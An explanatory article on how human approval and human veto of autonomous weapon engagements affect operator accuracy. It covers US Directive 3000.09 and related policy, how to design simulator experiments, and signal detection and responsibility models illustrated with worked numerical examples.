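# Human approval and human veto in autonomous weapon engagements: effects on operator accuracy and how experiments measure them

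## What it means for a human to be in or on the loop

Modern weapon systems can use software to detect, identify and attack targets with little human help. Militaries usually still give a person some part in each attack, commonly in one of two ways. With a *human in the loop* (approval), the system attacks only if a person approves. With a *human on the loop* (veto), the system attacks unless a person stops it. Neither arrangement depends on recent AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without human input at the time, also covers platforms that are decades old. One example is the Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles.

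To test whether the person's role makes attacks more accurate, an experimenter has operators use a simulated weapon, varies what they have to do, and counts the right and wrong attacks. This requires specifying exactly what the person does in each arrangement.

### One aircraft, four arrangements

Suppose a radar at an air base picks up an unidentified aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 250 metres per second. Before a missile can hit it, a person or a machine must detect it (separate it from birds and weather), identify it (enemy, friendly or civilian), decide to attack it, and carry that out. An *engagement* is the decision to attack a particular object or person, together with the attack that follows.

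| | Manual control | Approval (in the loop) | Veto (on the loop) | No supervision (out of the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator, with sensors | System | System | System |
| Identification | Operator | System proposes, operator checks | System decides, operator may check | System |
| Decision to attack | Operator | Operator, on the system's recommendation | System, unless the operator stops it | System |
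| Attack | Operator fires | System fires after approval | System fires when the time for a veto runs out | System fires |
| If the operator does nothing | No attack | No attack | Attack | Attack |

A manual operator and an approving operator may look at the same radar picture, but the approving operator starts from a conclusion the software has already reached and has to decide whether to believe it. Some arrangements fall between these columns, such as software that only gives advice, and researchers have sorted them on scales of up to ten levels.

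The person also has limited time. If the battery must fire before the aircraft comes within 10 kilometres, the aircraft has 30 kilometres left to fly and the crew has 120 seconds. If the software needs 20 seconds to classify the aircraft, the *review window* is 100 seconds, which is the time a person has to approve or stop the engagement. If ten aircraft arrive together, one operator has an average of ten seconds for each.

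Approval and veto differ in the *default action*, which is what the system does if the person does nothing, but this arithmetic is the same for both. Suppose the operator reviews only six of the ten aircraft. Under approval, the system does not attack the other four, and every enemy among them is a *missed engagement*, a failure to attack a legitimate target. Under veto, the system attacks the other four, and every friendly or civilian aircraft among them is a *wrongful engagement*. The steps are the same for a suspected military vehicle on a road, but a drone can often follow a vehicle for many minutes, so the operator is less likely to run out of time and leave the outcome to the default.

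### Identifying an enemy and obeying the rules

Operators do not attack everything they recognise as hostile. They work under *rules of engagement*, a military's orders on when, where, against whom and with what permission its members may use force. Militaries keep most of their actual rules secret and change them between missions, but these four are typical:

- The operator must positively identify the object, which means reaching reasonable certainty that it is a legitimate target.
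- The object must have committed a hostile act, such as firing, or shown hostile intent, such as turning in to attack.
- Nobody may attack inside a protected area, such as a civil air corridor or a set distance around a hospital.
- Some attacks need permission from a higher commander, for instance any attack that is likely to harm civilians.

An operator can identify an aircraft correctly and still break these rules, for example by firing on an enemy fighter that is crossing a civil air corridor or that headquarters has not yet cleared for attack. An operator who shoots down an airliner may have followed every rule as the facts then appeared, if the airliner had a dead radio and a failed transponder, was descending towards the base and did not respond to any warning. An operator who holds fire because an aircraft is in the corridor obeys the rules without finding out what the aircraft is.

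Identifying an aircraft and judging whether the rules permit an attack also require different information. Identification relies mostly on sensor data, which developers use to train classifiers. Permission to attack also depends on the aircraft's location, its actions so far, and perhaps a recent message from headquarters that nobody entered into the system. Software could identify 99 of 100 aircraft correctly and still recommend attacks that the rules forbid, so an experiment that measures only identification cannot show whether supervision improves compliance.

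### From control engineering to weapons policy

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller measures the state of a system, such as an aircraft's height, compares it with the intended state, issues a command and measures again. In older engineering usage, a human in the loop was a person who did the controller's job, such as a pilot flying by hand.

Hobbs and Li (2023) give the newer definitions in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, a primer from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance. "In the loop" now covers people who only approve actions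 as well as those who do the work by hand, so readers of older studies have to check which meaning the researcher intended.

Hobbs and Li also suggest when to use each arrangement. They suggest human approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision from on the loop suits cases where human decisions may be too slow and not every action needs approval, and leaving the person out suits cases where regular communication is impossible. These suggestions are based on speed and communication, so they don't settle which arrangement yields more correct decisions. Hobbs and Li call for more research on how the levels of involvement differ in safety, trust and ethics.

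Their paper also describes a case with the roles reversed, where the human acts by default and the automation can override. On the F-16 fighter, an automatic system takes over from the pilot only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Hobbs and Li, it has saved 13 pilots since 2014.

Writers on weapons policy borrowed the three loop terms and usually pair them with three official American categories: semi-autonomous weapons (in the loop), operator-supervised autonomous weapons (on the loop) and other autonomous weapons (out of the loop). The pairing is convenient but only roughly right, and the policy that defines the categories does not contain the word "loop".

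### What Directive 3000.09 requires

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, 2023). The revision did not change its core, according to an official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must also follow the applicable rules of engagement, which the directive does not define.

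The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The software may find targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot, provided the operator still decides what to attack, so human approval fits this category. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is human veto, and a stop button that the operator cannot press in time would not meet the definition. The directive does not specify how many seconds the operator must have.

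Changing a weapon from approval to veto therefore moves it from the semi-autonomous class to the autonomous one. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment as targets, not people. If an operator holds a veto, a battery that shoots down missiles aimed at a base can skip the senior review, but a drone that hunts vehicles along a road generally cannot.

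The semi-autonomous class also includes more than weapons that need an operator's approval for each attack. It includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only targets the operator selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank in general. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "semi-autonomous" alone whether the operator in an experiment approved every attack.

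Officials regularly describe the directive as if it required approval. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement. The Washington think tank CSIS called him "simply wrong" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Horowitz (2025) made the same correction three years later in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from 2026, a Defense Department official still maintains that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

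The directive's requirement for human judgment is hard to measure. Before a weapon goes into service, reviewers must verify that its interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. The directive gives no measure or threshold for this, although the wording seems to call for experiments. American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised text for leaving key terms ambiguous and for keeping the waivers.

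On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing senior review as current and treated its revision as one of the remedies under debate, which is weak evidence that the 2023 text was then still in force. Anyone who takes categories from the directive should cite the January 2023 version by date and check for a successor.

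The memorandum may indicate the direction. It calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A human veto meets that definition even if no human is required to approve engagements.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would also spell out what human judgment involves, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, give controllers adequate monitoring data, record how they selected targets, and comply with rules of engagement. Researchers could use those records to compare what the software proposed with what the person did. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate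 text's final passage uncertain.

### Which loop?

Critics object that "in the loop" does not specify which loop. People make decisions about force at several points. Developers decide what the software will count as hostile, a commander switches the system on for a certain area and period, and an operator may look at the aircraft on the screen. A commander who activates an air-defence battery at dawn has made a real decision, and might claim to be in the loop all day even if nobody examines any targets. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* raises this problem with OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon: without the full text, it is hard to know what the humans will be in the loop for. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. On that view, a person who signs off on the last step may be approving choices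 that software made much earlier.

The phrases used in place of "in the loop" are also vague. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, lists the wordings that governments prefer: "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO, and "meaningful human control" among 42 states in a joint statement of September 2025. A designer could not tell from any of these whether the operator must approve an engagement or only be able to veto it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

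Criticism of the phrase "human in the loop" is fair, but much weaker once the speaker names the decision involved. If the loop is a single engagement and the operator's data link fails while the aircraft is still 20 kilometres out, the system attacks if it needs only the absence of a veto, but not if it needs approval. In and on the loop therefore differ in who must act for an attack to happen, and an experimenter can reproduce that difference exactly in a simulator. The terms don't guarantee that the operator exercises judgment, since someone who approves two hundred attacks in a row without looking at the evidence is still, by definition, in the loop.

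So the definition alone doesn't justify requiring approval. Approval might prevent wrongful engagements, because no attack proceeds if a distracted or overloaded operator does nothing. For the same reason, it might lead to missed engagements. It might also become a habit of pressing the button and offer no protection. A veto might let a skilled operator concentrate on the doubtful cases, or it might leave the operator watching a screen until it is too late to object. The question is whether requiring approval produces better decisions than allowing a veto, and under what conditions.

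## Turning approval and veto into experimental conditions

The definitions of approval and veto leave many details of a simulator unspecified, such as whether an alarm sounds when the software recommends attacking an aircraft, whether the screen highlights "attack" in advance, and whether the operator can reverse a decision. Any of these could change how many wrongful engagements an operator prevents, so an experimenter studying approval and veto has to fix and record them all.

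### Ten levels of automation

Researchers often describe supervision modes with a ten-level scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* while reviewing the remote control of undersea vehicles. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular belief that a system is either automated or not.

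| Level | What the computer does | Supervision mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | |
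| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | No supervision |

Advice (level 4) and approval (level 5) can look almost the same on a screen. At level 4 the operator reads a suggestion and then enters a decision, while at level 5 the operator only has to accept the suggestion for the software to carry it out. From level 7 upwards the operator has no built-in chance to prevent the action, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards.

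Sharkey (2018) adapted the scale to weapons in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* and cut it to five levels. Approval is the third level and a time-limited veto is the fourth.

Critics faulted the original scale for giving no guidance on system design, though according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, its inventors never intended it to. Two teams can both build a "level 5" weapon simulator and give the operator quite different tasks. The scale works better for classifying existing systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) still uses it that way for data-analysis software, and found only five of the ten levels in use there.

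### Automating some functions and not others

A single number for the level of automation combines several functions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

The levels can differ widely within one system. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual behaviour by itself, and rates the tool at level 10 for acquisition and analysis. Decision and action stay at level 1 because the coach works out what the behaviour means and how to respond.

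For the air-defence battery under approval, "level 5" describes only the decision to attack. Two operators can both approve attacks at level 5, but one who can inspect the raw radar data is more likely to catch a mistake than one who sees only the software's conclusions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a related criticism, calling the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting" because it treats automation and human control as opposites, although a designer can aim for high levels of both.

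In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell criticised earlier drone studies for not separating the automation of flying, of navigation and of the mission itself, which made it hard to tell which change had affected the operator. In their own experiment, one person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The researchers held the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the support for the mission.

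### Six settings to write down

Once the experimenter has chosen which function to vary, six settings need an exact value in every condition:

- What is the default action?
- How long is the review window, and what starts the clock?
- What does the operator see, including alerts and the evidence behind a recommendation?
- Does the screen preselect the recommended answer?
- How many systems does one person supervise, and how many decisions arrive at once?
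- Can the operator attack something that the software did not flag?

The ten-level scale combines two variables, the default action and the review window. Level 6 includes a time limit and level 5 does not mention one, so an experimenter who follows the wording literally will impose a time limit only on the veto group. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), warns that the time pressure of a veto leads operators to neglect ambiguity and suppress doubt. That may well be right, but an incoming missile puts the same pressure on an operator who has to approve. Approval can also have a time limit. For example, one program in the *Scoping Review* proposes merging or splitting groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and acts only if the user accepts.

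Whether supervision can work depends on what the operator sees. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that a person in the loop sometimes has to decide using only the output of automated functions, with no independent way to evaluate it. If the screen shows only the word "hostile", an operator has no basis for catching an error, whether the task is to approve or to veto, and a study using that screen would reveal little about human judgment.

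Preselecting the system's answer changes the operator's task. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), each participant supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes. Each soldier needed a label of friendly, enemy or neutral. In the advice condition, participants read the drone's suggestion and chose a label from a menu. In the consent condition, which corresponds to approval, the menu already contained the drone's answer and participants only had to confirm it. Preselection saves effort, but it also makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing.

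The same participants could photograph and label soldiers that the drones had missed. Without an option like this, operators in every condition are unable to act on a target that the software fails to flag, however alert they are. The experiment could still measure how well they prevent wrongful engagements, but not whether they make up for the targets the software misses.

### Stopping an attack or correcting a record

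In the most automated condition of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drones armed and fired by themselves once they met preset criteria, such as being at the right target at the scheduled time. The operator had a level 6 veto and could stop each arming or firing using a box that appeared on the screen up to 30 seconds beforehand.

Rebensky and colleagues also call one of their conditions "veto", but they place it at level 7. In their task, which involved no attacks, the drone labelled the soldier, confirmed its own label and filed the item in a list of solved cases. Participants could open that list and change the label.

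In both experiments the software's choice stands if the operator does nothing, but they differ in what a late reaction can achieve. An operator who notices a wrong label a minute later can still correct the record completely, but can't undo a missile strike on an airliner. So only the level 6 version tests what a weapon operator with a veto has to do, which is to recognise the mistake and act before the weapon does. Level 7 correction resembles a different military task, such as revising a target list before anyone attacks from it. Averaging results from the two kinds of experiment as evidence about "veto" would therefore not accurately describe performance in either task.

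Policy writing also fails to separate vetoing an attack before it starts from aborting one already under way. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) present a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. Sharkey's fourth level gives a human limited time to veto a target. In their version, a program "selects and engages" targets while a supervisor can override its choices and abort the attack. This wording also covers an attack in progress, such as one by a missile that still accepts commands in flight. Experimenters can simulate such an abort, provided they state the last moment at which it works.

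The word "consent" also covers different arrangements in different studies. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe a ship's command system in which the crew and the software each build their own picture of the situation. At their consent level, the software compares the two pictures and points out disagreements. A crew member may therefore have reached a conclusion before learning the software's, whereas a consent participant in the drone study began with the drone's answer already in the menu. At their veto level, the software acts and alerts the crew, who can intervene, but the description doesn't specify a fixed time for intervening before the action. Anyone comparing published results therefore has to check what the system did in each condition.

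### When two settings change together

Rebensky and colleagues' consent and veto conditions differed in more than who made the final decision. Under consent, each new item stayed in an "urgent" tab until the participant dealt with it, whereas under veto it went straight to the "solved" tab. Switching to veto therefore reversed the default, removed the alert and moved the human check to after the action. Participants left more labelling mistakes uncorrected under veto, but the design can't show whether they trusted the drones too much or just had nothing to draw their attention to the mistakes.

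Their advice and consent conditions have a similar but smaller problem. Besides preselecting the label, the consent screen used the word "marked" for a drone's identification of a soldier as an enemy, while the advice screen used "thinks". The researchers suspect that the wording affected trust.

Cummings and Mitchell's conditions also differed in several ways. Manual operators read the mission schedule from a text table, while operators with a veto saw it on a coloured timeline. If the veto group had done better, the timeline might have been the reason. An intermediate condition had the same timeline without automatic arming and firing, so it is a fairer comparison with veto. But in none of the four conditions did the software propose each shot and wait for approval, so the experiment cannot compare approval with veto.

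To measure the effects of the veto and the alert separately, an experimenter can test all four combinations of approval or veto, with or without an alert. Suppose operators catch 8 of 10 seeded errors (mistakes planted in the software's recommendations) under approval with an alert, and 5 of 10 under veto without one. Either change could explain the difference. If two further groups catch 6 under approval without an alert and 7 under veto with one, then removing the alert reduces the number caught by two in either mode, and switching from approval to veto reduces it by one. The missing alert therefore accounts for two of the three additional errors that operators missed under veto.

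Some differences between conditions belong in the experiment. Operators with a veto usually press fewer buttons than operators who must approve each engagement. Any effect this has on their attention follows from the default action, so the experiment should measure it. Adding pointless clicks to the veto condition to equalize workload would remove part of the difference between veto and approval.

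Comparing whole packages can also be reasonable. A military choosing between two finished products will want to test them as they are, including their alerts. Such a test can show which product led to better decisions, but not that the veto was the reason.

### A specification for manual, approval and veto

The table below specifies a study with three conditions, using the air-defence battery from the earlier example and its review window of 100 seconds.

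| Setting | Manual | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the attack decision | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Detection | Software | Software | Software |
| Recommendation | None | "Attack" or "do not attack" | Same as approval |
| Evidence on screen | Radar track, transponder data, radio log, map of protected areas | Same | Same |
| Alert | Tone and flashing symbol when the window opens | Same | Same |
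| Review window | 100 seconds, with a visible countdown | Same | Same |
| Buttons | "Attack" and "do not attack", neither preselected | Same | Same |
| If the operator presses nothing | No attack | No attack | The software follows its recommendation |
| Changing a decision | Possible until the window closes | Same | Same |
| Moment of firing | When the window closes | Same | Same |
| After firing | Nobody can recall the missile | Same | Same |
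| Load | One battery, with the same number and timing of aircraft | Same | Same |
| Aircraft the software missed or advised leaving alone | Operator may attack | Same | Same |

The approval and veto conditions differ here only in what the system does if the operator doesn't respond, so a difference in accuracy between them must come from that default action and its effects on the operator. The manual and approval conditions differ only in whether the system makes a recommendation. The manual condition therefore keeps automatic detection, as in Rebensky and colleagues' study, so that operators don't have the additional task of finding the aircraft. The manual and veto conditions differ in both the recommendation and the default action, so a difference in accuracy between them could come from either or both.

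The default directly affects the outcome only when the software recommends an attack. If the software wrongly recommends leaving an enemy aircraft alone and the operator does nothing, there is no attack under either approval or veto. Any difference between the two conditions on those aircraft would have to come from how the operators divided their attention.

Giving both conditions the same two buttons lets operators record a decision either way. If the only button is "approve", an operator who presses nothing could have refused the attack or never looked at it, and if the only button is "stop", the operator could have agreed or never looked. This ambiguity remains when operators with two buttons press neither. The drawback of two buttons is that some operators with a veto may press "attack" every time out of habit, which would make their condition close to approval. The instructions should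 tell them that an attack will proceed if they press nothing, and the experimenter should report how often they press "attack" anyway.

Holding every shot until the window closes is also a compromise, since a real crew would often fire as soon as someone approved. But in the simulator, that would make approved attacks earlier than unvetoed ones, and operators under approval would lose the chance to change their minds. The manual condition also gives up some realism, because a crew without classification software could start work immediately and use all 120 seconds. An experimenter who cares more about fielded performance could restore these differences, but would then no longer know which one produced the result.

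### Checking that participants know the default

Even a clearly specified condition fails if the operator misunderstands it. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, review a series of US Air Force drone experiments and describe "mode errors", in which operators act on a false belief about how the automation is set. They inferred these errors from the finding that participants did better across several tasks when two consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not.

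Participants in an approval-and-veto study can also mistake which rule is in force, especially if each participant works under both. After half an hour under approval, a participant who switches to veto may assume that the weapon still won't fire without a response. The resulting wrongful engagements would lower the measured accuracy under veto, even if the participant had judged every aircraft correctly.

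Training can easily leave this gap. Rebensky and colleagues explained all four of their conditions with slides and videos, but participants practised only in manual mode, for three minutes, so they first used the veto in a scored mission. Cummings and Mitchell trained their participants for 90 to 120 minutes, until they reached basic proficiency.

Before each approval or veto block, the experimenter could briefly check the participant's understanding with two practice aircraft, one with the recommendation "attack" and one with "do not attack". For each, the participant says whether the battery will fire if nobody presses anything, and whether it will fire if the operator presses the button that contradicts the recommendation. Someone who guesses has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four answers right. The correct answers for approval and veto differ only on whether the battery will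 fire if nobody presses anything after a recommendation to attack, so an error on that question needs particular attention.

The participant then lets one practice countdown run out, watches the result, causes one attack and prevents another. Anyone who makes a mistake gets the explanation again and repeats the check with new aircraft. The manual block has no recommendation, so one question about what happens when the participant doesn't respond and the same practical exercise are enough.

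After the block, the experimenter should ask participants again what happens if the operator does nothing. A wrong answer suggests that the participant lost track of the mode while working. If many more people answer wrongly after veto than after approval, some of the difference in wrongful engagements may come from confusion about the rule. A clearer countdown label, such as "fires in 40 seconds unless you stop it", might remove that confusion.

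## Predicting how supervision changes accuracy

In the specification above, approval and veto differ only in what the system does when the operator presses nothing. Experimenters should estimate how much this difference could change the results before recruiting anyone, because detecting one extra wrongful engagement per hundred aircraft takes a far larger study than detecting ten. Without an estimate, they also can't tell whether a result is surprising. These estimates usually use signal detection theory, which describes how people or machines choose between two categories when the evidence is ambiguous.

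### Hits, false alarms and the cutoff

Suppose an air-defence operator combines everything on the screen, such as speed, heading and radio silence, into one score for how hostile an aircraft looks. Civilian aircraft score 0 on average and hostile aircraft score 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap, and an airliner with a broken radio can score higher than a bomber. The operator attacks whenever the score exceeds some cutoff.

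Attacking a hostile aircraft is a hit, and not attacking it is a miss, or missed engagement. Attacking a civilian aircraft is a false alarm, or wrongful engagement, and not attacking it is a correct rejection. With the cutoff at 1, the operator attacks 84% of the hostile aircraft and 16% of the civilian ones. Raising the cutoff to 2 lowers these rates to 50% and 2%. The operator is then more cautious but tells the two kinds of aircraft apart equally well.

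*Sensitivity*, written d', measures that ability. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here wherever the cutoff lies. Experimenters cannot see the scores in an operator's head, but they can work back from the decisions:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the first cutoff, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, so d' is about 2. An operator who guesses has a d' of 0.

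The *response criterion* is the position of the cutoff, which researchers express in two ways. The statistic c is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the two averages. It is 0 for the first cutoff and 1 for the second, and a negative c means a readiness to attack on weak evidence. The statistic β is how many times more likely a target is than a non-target to produce a score exactly at the cutoff.

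The best β depends on how common targets are and on what each error costs:

best β = (non-targets ÷ targets) × (cost of a wrongful engagement ÷ cost of a missed one)

Each cost is the difference in value between the wrong decision and the right one. If 20 of 100 aircraft are hostile and both errors are equally bad, the best β is 4, which puts the cutoff at about 1.7. The operator then makes 11.2 errors on average, compared with 15.9 at a cutoff of 1. If a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a missed one, the best β is 40, and an operator using it would attack only about 4 of the 20 hostile aircraft. A low hit rate can therefore result from sensible caution on ambiguous evidence or from a poor ability to tell hostile aircraft from others, and hit rates alone can't show which.

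The formula uses one average cost for each kind of error, but wrongful engagements range from a wasted missile to a destroyed airliner. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) criticise traditional signal detection work for typically ignoring this kind of variation and propose a framework that includes it.

### Why an ideal operator performs equally well under approval and veto

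Douer and Meyer applied signal detection theory to a supervised weapon. In their model, the software classifies each object as a target or a non-target, with its own sensitivity and criterion. The operator sees this classification and also has separate evidence, such as a camera image when the software used radar.

A rational operator uses the software's verdict to revise the odds that an object is a target before looking at the other evidence. Suppose the software flags 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets. Among 100 objects with 20 targets, it flags 18 targets and 8 non-targets, so a flagged object has a 69% chance of being a target. Only 2 of the 74 unflagged objects are targets, or 3%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best β is 0.44 for a flagged object and 36 for an unflagged one. A rational operator would therefore attack a flagged object unless the other evidence points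 clearly against it, and attack an unflagged one only on very strong evidence.

The operator in the model always reaches a decision and carries it out, so the default never takes effect and the same objects are attacked in both modes. Douer and Meyer conclude that, if time is ignored, the two modes do not always differ as much as people commonly think.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that moving from an approval requirement (level 5 of the automation scale), which they call a gate, to a veto (level 6), which they call a switch, changes the kind of causal role the person has, because the outcome no longer depends on the person contributing anything. Both this and Douer and Meyer's seemingly opposite view can be right, because Baum and Laux ask what happens when the person contributes nothing, and Douer and Meyer's operator always contributes. A measured difference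 in accuracy then has to come from engagements that the operator's judgment didn't reach in time, or from some effect of the mode on the judgment itself.

The simplest cause is lack of time, because a review window can close before the operator has looked. Attention can also fade during a long watch. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to this decline, where a falling hit rate could mean either lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. Approval and veto also require different amounts of effort. An operator who reviews all 26 flagged objects and agrees with about 19 presses a button about 19 times under approval and about 7 times under veto.

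The default may also influence the decision directly. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis in which making an option the default shifted choices towards it by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (a standardised difference between groups, unrelated to d'). The proposed explanations are that keeping the default saves effort, that people take it as a recommendation, and that they tend to leave things as they are. The research mostly covers choices such as retirement saving and organ donation, so the size of the effect can't be applied to weapons, but the direction may be the same. If so, operators with a veto would let through more attacks on both targets and non-targets. That would be a looser criterion, but not necessarily a change in d'.

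### A worked example with 100 objects

This example uses the same 100 objects and the same software, which flags 18 of the 20 targets and 8 of the 80 non-targets. The operator has time to review 70% of the flags, and approves 95% of the targets and 20% of the non-targets among those reviewed. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that nobody attacks an unflagged object, although Douer and Meyer's operator could, as could participants under the specification above. All the numbers are invented.

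Under approval, the weapon attacks only what the operator has reviewed and approved, which comes to 18 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 12.0 targets and 8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.1 non-targets. Under veto, it also attacks the 30% of flagged objects that the operator did not review, which adds 5.4 targets and 2.4 non-targets.

| | Correct engagements | Missed engagements | Wrongful engagements | Objects handled correctly |
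|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 18.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 90.0% |
| Approval, 70% reviewed | 12.0 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 90.9% |
| Veto, 70% reviewed | 17.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 93.9% |
| Either mode, all reviewed | 17.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 95.5% |

When operators review every flag, the two modes give identical results, as the model predicts. When they review 70% of flags, overall accuracy is three percentage points higher under veto. But overall accuracy counts a missed target and a destroyed airliner as one error each. Veto avoids 5.4 missed engagements and adds 2.4 wrongful ones, so approval is preferable only if a wrongful engagement is more than 5.4 ÷ 2.4 = 2.25 times as bad as a missed one. Many people would put the ratio for an airliner far above that. The crew of a ship under missile attack might put it lower, since a missile they fail to shoot down may kill them.

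The threshold of 2.25 is the ratio of true to false flags, 18 ÷ 8. As long as the operator reviews the same share of flags in both modes, the threshold does not depend on that share or on the operator's skill. It does depend on how common targets are. If only 5 of the 100 objects were targets and the software kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, it would flag 4.5 targets and 9.5 non-targets. The threshold would then fall to 0.47, and approval would be preferable even if a wrongful engagement were only half as bad as a missed one. An experimenter who makes targets common to collect data faster therefore makes veto look better.

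The assumption that operators review the same share of flags in both modes may well be wrong. Operators with a veto press fewer buttons and might use the time saved to review 90% of the flags, while operators under approval still review 70%. Approval would then be better only if the cost ratio exceeded about 4.7. If the veto instead led operators to relax and review only 50%, the threshold would drop to about 1.5. The share of flags that operators review in each mode is therefore one of the most useful things an experiment can measure.

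The operator's sensitivity, d', is the same under approval and veto. On the reviewed flags, it is z(0.95) − z(0.20), or about 2.5, in both modes. An analyst who calculates d' from the final outcomes for all 100 objects would instead get 2.4 under approval and 2.8 under veto, and could wrongly conclude that a veto sharpens the operator's judgment. These two values differ because the final outcomes combine the operator's decisions with outcomes set by the default.

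### How much of the outcome the operator determines

Douer and Meyer's main purpose was to measure how much the person contributes to the outcome. They call this causal responsibility, as distinct from moral or legal responsibility, and define it as

H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the operator's decision to attack or not, and Y is the software's verdict. H(X) is the entropy of the decision, which measures its uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the operator always makes the same decision and 1 if attacking and not attacking are equally likely. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the decision once the verdict is known. If the operator always follows the software, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0%. If knowing the verdict doesn't help predict the decision, the share is 100%.

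In the invented example with every flag reviewed, the operator attacks 18.7 of 100 objects, so H(X) is 0.70 bits. The decision is certain for unflagged objects. The operator attacks 72% of flagged objects, which leaves 0.86 bits of uncertainty about each one. Flagged objects make up 26% of the total, so H(X|Y) is 0.26 × 0.86, or 0.22 bits. The human share is 0.22 ÷ 0.70, or about 32%.

In the model, the operator's share depends mostly on the ratio between the two sensitivities. A rational operator's share is below 20% when the software's d' is more than double the operator's, and close to zero when it is triple. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are very sensitive and 60–80% if both are poor, because a weak aid adds little to even a weak operator's own evidence. Douer and Meyer calculated these figures by assuming that targets make up 20% of objects and that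 a wrongful engagement is two-thirds as bad as a missed one, a valuation few militaries would officially accept. They report that the conclusions hold for other values, provided that the operator and the software's designers use the same ones.

If the values differ, the share can rise steeply. With software three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10% when their criteria are similar, but 40–50% when one criterion is more than ten times the other. An operator who is very anxious to avoid hitting civilians has good reason to overrule software that its designers set to miss no targets, even if the software is more sensitive.

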